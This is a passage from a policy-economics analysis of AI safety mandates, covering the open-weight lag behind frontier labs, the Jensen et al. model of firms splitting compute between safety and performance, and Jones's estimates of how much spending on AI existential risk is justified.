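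Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. For each lead, the table gives the compute multiplier that would use it up if the developer took the whole penalty as delay, and the equivalent price share.

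| Lead | *k* that ends it, six-month doubling | Price share | Price share, three-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (all open-weight models) | 1.4 | 17% | 34% |
| 4 months (average in 2026) | 1.6 | 23% | 43% |
| 4.4 months (task length) | 1.7 | 25% | 47% |
| 177 days (American open-weight models) | 2.0 | 32% | 59% |
| 6–7 months (cybersecurity) | 2.0–2.2 | 33–38% | 60–67% |

With effective compute doubling every six months, a developer that needed 42 percent more computing would lose its lead over Kimi. The added cost is about 17 percent of the price, not far above the 9 to 15 percent of a new tanker's price that pays for its double hull. A shipowner can therefore tolerate a cost of roughly the size that could eliminate an AI lab's lead. A lab with plenty of spare chips could keep its lead by spending money on the extra computing.

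The lead is uncertain. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and the labs may have had stronger ones in private for months. The gap also changes with every release. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, then grew while no better open-weight model appeared. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but a single strong closed release could undo that.

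A lab can also lose its lead and still win the market. In Gan's contest, a lab three months ahead of a single rival has a 56 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 50 percent if they are level. Losing a lead would matter much more if the first lab past some threshold won everything, but Gan's value of 0.075 implies a milder race.

Current prices suggest that many buyers care more about a small difference in ability than about money. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. Customers kept buying Fable 5, although some surely did so for security or support, or out of habit. For buyers who care most about ability, a safer model that cost more would be easier to sell than a cheaper one that was slightly less capable.

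Followers may also depend on the leaders for some of their progress. Anthropic screens for attempts to copy its model's abilities, which suggests that it thinks some rivals advance partly by imitation. If the leaders slowed down, those rivals would have less to imitate and might slow down too. Nobody knows by how much, so a mandate that relied on this effect would be risky.

### How firms divide computing between safety and performance

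Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what competing firms do when computing becomes cheaper or more expensive. Each firm buys computing at the going price and spends an amount *x* on performance and *z* on safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *Bx*^β and *s* = *Az*^α / *p*^θ.

Here *s* is the odds that the firm avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are the firm's productivity in each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly more computing improves safety and performance. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe, so a high θ means a large alignment tax.

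A firm's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless any firm causes a disaster, in which case no firm gets the prize and every firm suffers a loss. In another version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A computer program searches for an equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing only its own spending.

When computing becomes more expensive, two identical firms buy less of it for both purposes. If both amounts change by a factor *m*, safety changes by a factor *m*^(α − θβ). More expensive computing therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

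Suppose α and β are both 0.5, each firm has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and both firms halve their computing. If θ is 2, each firm's chance rises to 85 percent, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0, the chance falls to 74 percent, because the firms do less safety work and weaker systems are no easier to make safe.

This complicates the argument from falling prices. Cheaper computing makes a safer system easier to afford, but if θ is high, competing firms will spend the savings on performance and end up less safe. A safety mandate would have to prevent that. If θ is low, a tax on computing could reduce safety, even if every firm paid it.

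In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one firm makes a disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. A small subsidy may do harm by intensifying the race. Helping the more cautious firm can also backfire if its rival responds by cutting back on safety.

Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by running the program on many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general. In their model, firms choose only once, buy nothing except computing, know everything about each other, and can't enter or leave the race. A better system brings no reward beyond a higher chance of winning. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. The small losses from good safety training suggest that θ is low for today's models. But those methods mostly teach models to refuse requests, and θ could be much higher for systems that people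 can't supervise.

### How much the harm could justify

Car safety equipment returned about 23 times its cost in 2019, so Americans could have justified paying far more for it. If advanced AI might kill everyone, the justifiable cost of making it safe could be larger than for any earlier product.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American agencies assign to each life saved. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The right amount to spend also depends on how effective the spending is, because it may not remove the risk.

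In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives in about ten years. If people spend *x*, the risk is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction that money can remove, and α (unrelated to the α above) is how effective the money is. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at a half. It also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. People care only about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

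The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

In the model's baseline solution, effectiveness is 0.275, meaning that spending 1 percent more on safety cuts the risk by 0.275 percent. The remaining risk is 0.67 percent, and a life is worth about 102 years of consumption. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.19, the optimal ratio of safety spending to the rest of GDP. People should therefore spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

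The right amount to spend varies a lot with the assumptions. It is 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people also value one future generation as large as the present one. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and most other assumptions over wide ranges. The right amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs but zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was small and the spending ineffective.

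These amounts can also be converted to price shares. If a country spends a fraction *g* of its GDP on AI before any safety cost, and a further fraction *h* is worth spending on safety, the price share is *h* / (*g* + *h*). The table assumes that all safety spending is added to the price of AI and that people use as much AI as before.

| Worth spending on safety | AI at 0.5% of GDP | AI at 2% of GDP | AI at 5% of GDP |
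|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 8.1% (average of simulations) | 94% | 80% | 62% |
| 15.8% (baseline) | 97% | 89% | 76% |
| 29.5% (one future generation) | 98% | 94% | 86% |

While AI is a small part of the economy, Jones's numbers can justify spending a larger share of AI's price on safety than any past mandate required. They justify a 98 percent share only in the most favourable case in the table. The justifiable share shrinks as AI spending grows, because the safety cost then applies to much more AI.

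The biggest omission for this comparison is lost capability. Jones assumes that income stays the same however people deal with the risk, but a safer design might delay new medicines or slow growth. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI lowered mortality enough. The effectiveness of the spending is also a guess, and whether a measure is worth adopting depends on how well it works as well as on its price.

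Giving up a moderate share of AI services may still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan supposes that customers give up 11.5 percent of the AI services they would otherwise get while AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human experts. In the model, moving the computing behind those services into safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. The sacrifice is close to the 10 percent threshold for a substantial tax. The benefit depends on untested assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

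Customers might not have to make that sacrifice. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs went to work other than serving paying customers. With that much computing in research, it is cheaper in the economic model to take the extra computing for safety from capability research. Prices could then stay the same, but customers would wait longer for better AI models.

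Voters may not accept a large cost even if it is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already calls for far more spending on catastrophic risks. They think democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for the sake of future generations. Jones's baseline avoids this problem by counting only people already alive.

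Support for slower AI is broad and not new. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent of American voters preferred slowing AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. In 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI. But neither the poll question nor the letter included a price for slowing down, so this support might weaken if people had to pay for it. Many people opposed the table-saw rule and the seat-belt interlock even though both were meant to protect them.

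The pandemic is better evidence of willingness to pay, because people bore the cost. Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. But they could see the deaths and expected the sacrifice to be temporary. Under an AI mandate, they would have to pay before a catastrophe, possibly for many years, and trust experts who disagree about the danger.
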